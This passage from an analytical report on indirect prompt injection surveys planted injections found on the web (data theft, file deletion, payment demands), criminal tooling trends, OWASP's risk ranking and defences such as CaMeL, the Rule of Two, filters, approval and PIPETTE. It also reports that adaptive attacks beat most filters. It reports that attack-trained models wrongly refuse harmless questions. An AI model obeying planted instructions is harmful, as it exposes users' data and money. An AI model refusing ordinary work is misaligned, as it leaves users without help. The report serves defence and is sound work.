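An operator can be an attacker too, but many of the aims look defensive. Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. In the combined set, about 4,000 injections were meant to protect the site's data from AI systems, about 3,000 to expose AI bots, and about 1,500 to improve or damage somebody's reputation. The most common template was an instruction for the model to return random numbers. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the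 cases, so most people who wrote injections were probably copying.

These injections seldom worked in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing them. Smaller models that received the page as plain text complied most often, at 8%. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, such as comments and metadata. Converting the page to plain text removes the signs that this text was hidden, as it does with hidden text in a PDF.

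Google also searched Common Crawl for phrases typical of injections, used Gemini to judge whether the text was out of place, and had people review what remained. Many of the injections were pranks, requests to add helpful context to a summary, or attempts to promote a business. Some were meant to keep AI systems away, including one that sent them to a page that never finished loading. A small number were meant to steal data, and several contained commands to delete the user's files.

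Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to succeed, and it found few of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. But it saw a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives only the percentage, so the number of pages could have risen from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

The two studies agree, but they used the same archive and method, so they miss the same kinds of attack. Their archive, Common Crawl, omits most social media and contains no private email or calendars, so neither study would have found the email in EchoLeak or the invitation in the Gemini attack.

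Google and the security company Forcepoint published separate searches of public websites in the same week of April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint thinks that shared wording across several sites points to organised tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* lists what Forcepoint found. One text was meant to obtain a secret key, and another to make a coding assistant delete files. A third contained a payment link, an amount of $5,000 and full instructions for paying.

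Forcepoint argues that such exact details show the third text was a real attack rather than a probe. These details are good evidence of intent, but they do not show that any agent paid. In July 2026, Mascellino reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that another security company, Zscaler, had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency.

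### What criminals discuss and publish

Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents through indirect prompt injection. The security company Bitsight studied 16 underground forums and found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67% from February to August 2026 (Help Net Security, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, 2026).

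That figure combines three subjects, so the rise for prompt injection alone could be larger or smaller. Overall AI-related discussion grew by 45% over the same months, so the three subjects' share of it grew by only about 15% (1.67/1.45). Jailbreaking, which people mostly use to get a model's help with their own crimes, was still the most popular topic.

Some of the tools that alarm researchers do not attack language-model applications. MONST3R-AI, a product in the Bitsight study, uses stolen keys to commercial models to scan other people's systems for weaknesses. Its victims lose money and security without anyone injecting anything into their assistants. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight cannot verify.

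There is firmer evidence of attacks through add-ons. The same study mentions FakeGit, a campaign that used about 7,600 fraudulent code repositories to spread malware. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers. These are attempted attacks that rely on a person or agent installing the wrong software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 published skills. The number it blocked as malicious grew from about 600 to over 3,000 during the first half of 2026. The later figure is roughly one skill in 300, a share that could not be calculated from Ox Security's percentages of flagged components.

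Neither the web studies nor the forum study identifies a person or company that lost data or money to prompt injection. Such losses may have gone unnoticed, but we cannot count them from planted text and forum posts.

### OWASP's ranking

OWASP publishes a list of the ten most serious risks to language-model applications. The August 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, as the 2025 edition did. SC Media gives the full order.

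| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes what the model does |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Private data reaches the wrong person |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, rights or freedom than it needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or component from elsewhere is compromised |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Somebody corrupts the data or the model |
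| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests run up costs or exhaust the service |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A believable wrong answer leads to a wrong action |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Outsiders learn the developer's instructions or tool descriptions |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Somebody manipulates retrieval or extracts data through it |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's text |

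Earlier editions of OWASP's ranking relied on the judgement of practitioners. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, according to the software security company ReversingLabs. Of these records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for automatic classifiers to assign them to a risk. The practitioners' vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. OWASP chose these weights so that a single noisy year of data could not overrule the vote.

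Practitioners ranked prompt injection first in the vote, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record.

A weighted average of ranks would not have kept prompt injection in first place. It ranked first in the vote and 11th at best in the incidents, so it would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the vote and the incidents fully agreed about sensitive information disclosure. If both placed it second, it would score 2 and come first. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than ranks, such as scores that reflect how far one risk led another, or used its own judgement to decide the final order.

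OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which fewer clean exploits reach a public database because "teams fight injection hard", as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes it. This is plausible because security researchers found EchoLeak before any known criminal did, and current models resist most simple injections.

The explanation would fit almost any low count. The databases would also show few incidents if few criminals had tried these attacks, or if victims had not noticed them. We could distinguish these possibilities if we knew how many attempts companies block, or whether poorly defended companies suffer more incidents than well-defended ones. Public incident records are a poor source for either.

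Some prompt injections may also be recorded under another name. Vulnerability databases often classify a flaw by the mistake in the code rather than by how the attacker's text arrived. For example, an attacker exploits the flaw in Vanna.AI's chart feature through prompt injection, but the public record classes it as code injection. If OWASP's classifiers did the same with similar cases, the count for prompt injection would be too low even if defenses had no effect on it.

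The security company Citadelo concludes from the count that exploitation of prompt injection in real products is becoming rarer. But a single year's data cannot show a trend, and the one trend that Google measured went up. Google's other findings do give the sceptics some support, because it found few serious attempts at data theft on the public web, and the attackers behind them seemed to be experimenting. Good defences would explain why attackers plant so little advanced text only if those defences had already discouraged them.

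OWASP contributors do not quite agree about how well the defences work. Advait Patel, who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the low incident count is a sign that the defences are working. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in the same article that attackers are improving faster than models learn to detect them. Both could be right if the protection comes mainly from the software around the model, but the incident data do not show whether it does.

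The vote records what security practitioners worry about, and many of them work for companies that sell protection. OWASP (2026) lists several such companies among the project's sponsors. The voters may still be right, but these are reasons not to treat first place as a measurement.

On present evidence, prompt injection is easy to attempt and still works too often, but recorded harm from it is rare. Its first place in the vote is therefore easier to defend as a warning about what attackers could do than as a claim about what they usually do. The vote matches recorded incidents much better for excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. An assistant with too many permissions can do damage after an injection or an ordinary mistake, so even a developer who thinks prompt injection is overrated has good reason to limit what the assistant can access.

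## Which parts of the attack surface can be removed, and which only guarded?

A developer can remove a route that an attacker might use, or leave it open and guard it. If a mail assistant cannot load remote images, no email can make it leak data through one, however the attacker words the message. If the assistant can load them and a filter checks incoming mail for suspicious instructions, an attacker only has to find wording that the filter misses.

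Under the original definition, removing a route removes an entry point, exit point, channel or data item from the attack surface. Narrowing permissions keeps the resource but lowers its damage potential. For example, an assistant that can search only mail exchanged with suppliers cannot leak a discussion of salaries. Filters, warnings and training don't change the resources or their permissions, but they lower the probability that an attack succeeds, which Manadhata and colleagues had set to 1.

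Removal has to be complete to work. Copilot's list of permitted image sites still let data out through Teams, and turning off web search in Rovo left the tool that opened web pages available. Removal also takes features away from users. Many employees would miss an assistant's ability to send mail, though few would miss remote images in its replies.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

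CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets an agent keep its tools but limits what untrusted text can make the agent do with them. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes three components. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A reading model extracts information from untrusted text and has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It also gives every value labels, called capabilities, that record its source and who may read it.

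Suppose the employee types "Send Priya in purchasing the delivery date from the supplier's latest email." The task would run as follows.

1. The planning model receives the request and a list of tools, but no mail. It writes a program with three steps: fetch the supplier's latest email, ask the reading model for the delivery date, and send the date to Priya.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it as coming from the supplier.
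3. The reading model receives the email and returns "12 March". The interpreter stores this in a variable that keeps the email's label. The planning model receives neither the email nor the date.
4. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function that checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and either allows or denies the call. The employee named the recipient, so the policy allows it.

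Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward a contract to a stranger. The reading model may try to follow it, but it cannot fetch the contract or send anything, and the program has no step that does either. The instruction can only change what the reading model returns. Priya might then receive a false date or a strange sentence, and CaMeL would not prevent that.

The labels are needed when untrusted text supplies an argument. If the employee asks the assistant to send the contract to the address given in the supplier's email, the program is what the employee wanted, but the email's author chooses the recipient. A policy can deny the call because the address came from outside and only the company's staff may read the contract. The policy would also block sending the contract to an honest supplier, so somebody has to decide which exceptions to allow.

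CaMeL therefore works even if every injection succeeds against the reading model. But it relies on the developer to write good policies, and on the user's request containing no hostile text. If an employee pastes an attacker's paragraph into the request, that paragraph goes directly to the planning model.

### CaMeL on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) is a set of 97 everyday tasks for agents in office work, banking, travel and the chat service Slack, with 629 security test cases. Each test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. According to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), a program decides whether the attack succeeded by checking the agent's tool calls and the final state of the simulated accounts.

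In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with two small open models. They used five kinds of ready-made attack, each on 420 pairs of tasks and goals, and then ran the 97 tasks without any attack.

| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 33.29% | 44.48% | 60 of 97 |
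| Qwen3-4B | CaMeL | 1.71% | 37.05% | 56 of 97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 13.48% | 33.05% | 39 of 97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CaMeL | 1.33% | 27.95% | 40 of 97 |

CaMeL stopped most of the attacks and caused few extra failures on ordinary tasks, at least for these models, which failed many of the tasks anyway. With a larger model, CaMeL might cause fewer failures, because the model might write better programs, or more, because the model could have done the harder tasks without CaMeL. He and colleagues do not explain the few attacks that succeeded. Some may have needed only to change an argument in a tool call that the program was already going to make.

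Tasks are most at risk when the next step depends on what the agent reads. He et al. attribute CaMeL's losses to legitimate tool calls that it blocks for this reason. The instruction "Deal with whatever the supplier needs" is an extreme example, because the planning model cannot write the program without knowing what the supplier's email asks for.

CaMeL can also be slow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) reports delays of over ten seconds when the reading model processes about ten emails. It suggests reusing programs for common requests, extracting data from structured files with ordinary code, and giving the reading model several items at once. In internal tests, the first two together reduced token use and delay by up to half. The proposed lookup requires the same wording each time, so the benefit of reuse depends on how repetitive the requests are. When the reading model is given several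 emails at once, a hostile email could distort what the model extracts from the others.

CaMeL checks its policies at each tool call, so a program could send two messages before the interpreter denies the third. To prevent this, *CaMeLoT* verifies the program before it runs, using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

### Design patterns for agents

CaMeL is one example of a broader approach. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to be reliably safe. They propose building agents for narrower purposes, and describe six patterns for preventing untrusted text from triggering harmful actions once an agent has read it.

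| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Get the model to choose the wrong action, if the attack is in the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the arguments, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the wrong answer for the attacker's own document |
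| Dual LLM | One model uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has none | Falsify what the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's request before the model processes the results | Influence the first step, or attack through the results |

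CaMeL uses the "code, then execute" pattern and adds labels and policies. The patterns higher in the table are not necessarily weaker. Nothing in a document can affect an action selector, because its model never reads documents, but this also means it cannot summarise an email.

Map-reduce suits tasks that a developer can split by document. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. A separate model call reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file included among the invoices, which they could also have done by sending a real invoice, but that file cannot affect how the others are classified.

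Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their patterns to ten applications, including an assistant for email and calendars. They think such an assistant rarely needs to choose its actions based on untrusted text, so fixing its plan in advance should make it only slightly less useful. One of their examples shows that attacks are still possible with a fixed plan. The user asks the assistant to answer an email with the information the sender wants. The plan is always to read the email, search the mailbox and reply, but the email determines what the assistant searches for. A hostile sender could get the assistant to look up something confidential and put it in the reply without changing the plan.

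CaMeL's labels could prevent this if the policy forbids sending internal information to outsiders, but answering the sender's question may require sending some. The interpreter cannot distinguish a delivery address the supplier should have from a price it should not have unless somebody has labelled the two differently.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), as quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), gives developers a simpler test. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following three properties within a session.

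- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's Rule of Two is close to Willison's "lethal trifecta", and McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, says it generalises the trifecta. Willison's third element covers only ways to send data out, while Meta's also includes actions such as deleting a file. The Rule of Two is easier to apply than the design patterns because a developer can check an agent against it without redesigning the agent. But it treats the agent as a single unit, so it can't account for the protection in a design like CaMeL, where one component reads strangers' mail and another chooses the tools.

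A diagram accompanying the rule labels every combination of two properties "Safe", which is too strong. As with Willison's test, an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm, for instance by misleading its user or posting false information. The rule's text is more careful, since there the rule is described only as a way to avoid the most serious consequences.

Counting the properties by session is also difficult when an agent has a memory. A session that reads no new mail would seem to have only two of the properties, but the agent could recall a false fact planted by an earlier email. The developer would have to count recalled memories as untrustworthy input.

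The main objection is that useful assistants often need all three properties. Meta's own example is an "Email-Bot" that reads new mail from various senders, looks through the existing inbox and sends replies. Evoke Security (2025) calls the rule a good step but thinks this example exposes faulty logic, and it quotes Meta's warning that the rule is not a "finish line". According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. For the mail assistant, this means asking the employee for approval, so the rule's value depends on how well employees check what they approve.

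### Filters and warnings against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. For each defence, Nasr's team chose an attack that adjusts its wording in response to earlier results, and gave it plenty of computing power. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

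| Type of defence | Example | Ready-made attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Marking which text to trust, or repeating the user's request | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard, the most resistant of four | Not given here | 71% |
| Hidden test of the model's behaviour | MELON, which runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | Not given here | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the method |

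Nasr and colleagues held a competition with over 500 participants, who collectively succeeded on every case in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded on 69%.

These results show that a determined attacker can beat the defences, but not how much effort it would take in practice. The attack on the filters used the filter's verdict and confidence score from each try, which a stranger emailing a company would not normally see. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. CaMeL, which five of the researchers had helped design, was not among the 12 defences tested, so the study is not evidence that it would have held up better.

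In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared warnings and filters with a fixed check on the model's output. They put three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and had an attack program make ten attempts per round to extract them. Written warnings failed in round 49, and a filter on the user's input failed in round 39. Repeating the security rules at the end of the prompt lasted longest of the defences that depended on a model, but it failed in round 277. The output check, which blocked any reply containing part of the chatbot's instructions, had no leaks in 500 rounds, even when the researchers repeated the test.

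That result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers detected leaks in nearly the same way as the check did, by searching the reply for the exact text. A reply that altered a secret could have passed the check and gone uncounted. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells testing tools that the paper recommends. The check would also do little for the mail assistant, which has no short list of secret phrases to look for. The paper's advice to keep secrets out of the prompt is more widely useful, because the model can't leak a secret it hasn't been given.

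### What training teaches a model to avoid

A defence can also fail by rejecting harmless text. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that train a model on examples of attacks. The attack usually comes late in the prompt in those examples, so the researchers suspected that the models had learned to treat whatever comes last as a likely attack.

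To check, they put two harmless exam questions in one prompt, using 1,204 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. An unprotected Llama 3 model refused the second question 4% of the time. After StruQ training, it refused the second question 90% of the time but the first only 6% of the time. A mail assistant normally places the text of emails after the employee's request, so a model that behaves this way could reject much of the mail it is supposed to summarise.

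Li and colleagues also tested whether certain words cause false alarms. The commercial filter Lakera Guard rejected 9.1% of 3,978 ordinary harmless prompts, but 58.5% of 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "override". The words explain only part of that increase, because Lakera Guard still rejected 47.7% of the 113 prompts after the researchers removed those words. The words mattered much more for another filter, ProtectAI, whose rejection rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8% without them. The trained models were far less sensitive. Their refusal rates on the 113 prompts ranged from about 3 percentage points below to 12 points above those of the same models without the training.

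The study covered older open models and two training methods. It shows that a defense can block a high share of attacks while badly damaging ordinary work, so a developer has to measure both.

### PIPETTE

He and colleagues set out to train agents that resist new attacks and still do their jobs. They first compared training examples from the two attack programs described earlier, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith had found more working attacks against Qwen3-4B, but after the model was trained on them, the most successful of three new attacks still worked on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 after training on RL-Hammer's attacks. The larger set of attacks also gave the weaker defence in two of the other three comparisons. With 40 tasks, some of this may be chance, but it fits the finding that attack programs tend to repeat the same few tricks.

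PIPETTE changes both the attack program and what the agent learns. The attack program keeps a list of the tricks it has already used and earns an extra reward when an attack works in a way the list does not cover. The agent then learns to check, before it acts, whether the text it has just read contains an instruction and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request.

Ordinary training gives the agent one score for the whole task, so giving up counts as just as bad as obeying the attacker. PIPETTE adds a score for each token in the agent's response. The developer planted the injection and knows where it is, so the training program can calculate how likely the token would be if the model had been told to ignore the injection, and how likely if it had been told to follow it:

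token score = log( probability if told to ignore ÷ probability if told to follow )

A token that continues the user's task gets a positive score, and one that serves the attacker gets a negative score. For example, a token with a probability of 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second scores log 3, or about 1.1.

He and colleagues trained the agents on 560 cases from a different benchmark. They then tested the agents on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and on 40 AgentDojo cases where an attack program had up to 248 tries at each.

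| Model | Defence | Cases in which the attack succeeded, of 40 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 5 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 1 | 40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 28 | 91 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 12 | 82 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2 | 90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 37 | 49 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 4 | 48 |

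PIPETTE made almost no difference to ordinary work, while the agent completed about ten fewer tasks with each of the two older training methods. Filters can also interfere with the user's task. Against one kind of ready-made attack on Qwen3-4B, the filter PromptGuard let through 0.24% of attempts and PIPETTE 1.43%. But PromptGuard discards the whole document when it finds something suspicious, so the agent completed the user's task only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for PIPETTE.

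The attack program in these tests was probably much weaker than a determined attacker. It ran on a model with only 4 billion parameters and beat Meta-SecAlign in 5 of 40 cases, whereas Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time with a similar kind of search. The two tests differ in other ways, but the gap is large enough that PIPETTE's low numbers may not hold against a stronger attack. An attack with a larger budget might succeed more often, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

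On ready-made attacks, PIPETTE also did slightly better than CaMeL, with average attack success rates below 0.5% on both small models. This does not show that PIPETTE is safer, because He and colleagues did not test CaMeL against an attacker who adapts. A model trained with PIPETTE has to recognise each new trick, while CaMeL withholds tools from the model that reads the untrusted text. A developer could use both, since training CaMeL's reading model with PIPETTE might make it return fewer false values.

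### Asking the user

Approval keeps a tool available but requires a person to allow each use. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this suits a mail assistant fairly well, because someone who asks for an email expects to review it before it is sent. It suits other agents less well. For example, an assistant that manages files might ask for approval of many system commands, which most users would not understand.

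The check's value depends on what the employee sees. A prompt such as "Send reply to supplier?" reveals almost nothing. The application should show every recipient, the full text and any attachments, taken directly from the tool call, because an attacker who controls the model can make a model-written summary look harmless. Invisible characters can carry data past even a careful reader of the full text, so the application should remove them. Checking a message by ear, on a phone or smartwatch, is even harder.

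Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn developers against letting an assistant message an employee's coworkers without approval, even though these messages keep data inside the company. An attacker could use the assistant to ask a coworker to approve a payment or ignore a security alert, and the request would come from the employee's own address.

People may also approve requests out of habit. An employee who approves 20 messages a day and meets one hostile request a year approves roughly 5,000 harmless ones in between. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that tired and overloaded users are a risk, but they do not measure how often such users approve something harmful. Approval can also be automatic, as it was after the user in Ox Security's test chose "always allow" and when a default setting approved every call in the Gemini CLI attack. Neither case shows how often an attentive user makes a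 mistake. To find out, researchers would have to mix a few hostile requests into weeks of ordinary work and count how many users approve.

Asking the employee less often should help. With CaMeL, the application could ask only when a policy would otherwise deny a call, and use the labels to show why: "This address came from the supplier's email, and the attachment is internal." The employee would then have a specific question to answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also suggest that tracking where data comes from could make human checks more effective.

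### The mail assistant again

The table applies five of these measures to the main routes in the assistant's inventory. "Closed" means no wording can open the route if the software works as intended. "Guarded" means an attack is less likely to succeed but still possible.

| Route | No outside images or links in replies | Sending only to colleagues | CaMeL | Filter or training | Approval before sending |
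|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry: instructions in messages and attachments | Open | Open | Can change values, but not the plan | Guarded | Open |
| Entry: instructions in saved facts | Open | Open | Can change values, if the facts keep their labels | Guarded | Open |
| Exit: email to an outsider | Open | Closed | Limited by the policy | Guarded | Guarded |
| Exit: email to a colleague | Open | Open | Limited by the policy | Guarded | Guarded |
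| Exit: remote image or link | Closed | Open | Open, unless a policy covers the display | Guarded | Open |
| Exit: saving a fact | Open | Open | Limited by the policy | Guarded | Open |
| Exit: false statement to the employee | Open | Open | Open | Guarded | Open |

Blocking outside images and links is the obvious first step, because it closes an exit completely and inconveniences the employee little. Restricting mail to colleagues closes another, but the assistant could then no longer answer the supplier. A company that wants the assistant to send those replies has to keep the exit and guard it with either a policy, which will sometimes block a legitimate reply, or employee approval, which relies on the employee's attention.

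No measure in the table closes the last route. If the supplier's email gives a false delivery date, the assistant can report it without calling a tool or breaking a policy, and the employee will find out only by checking the date against another source.
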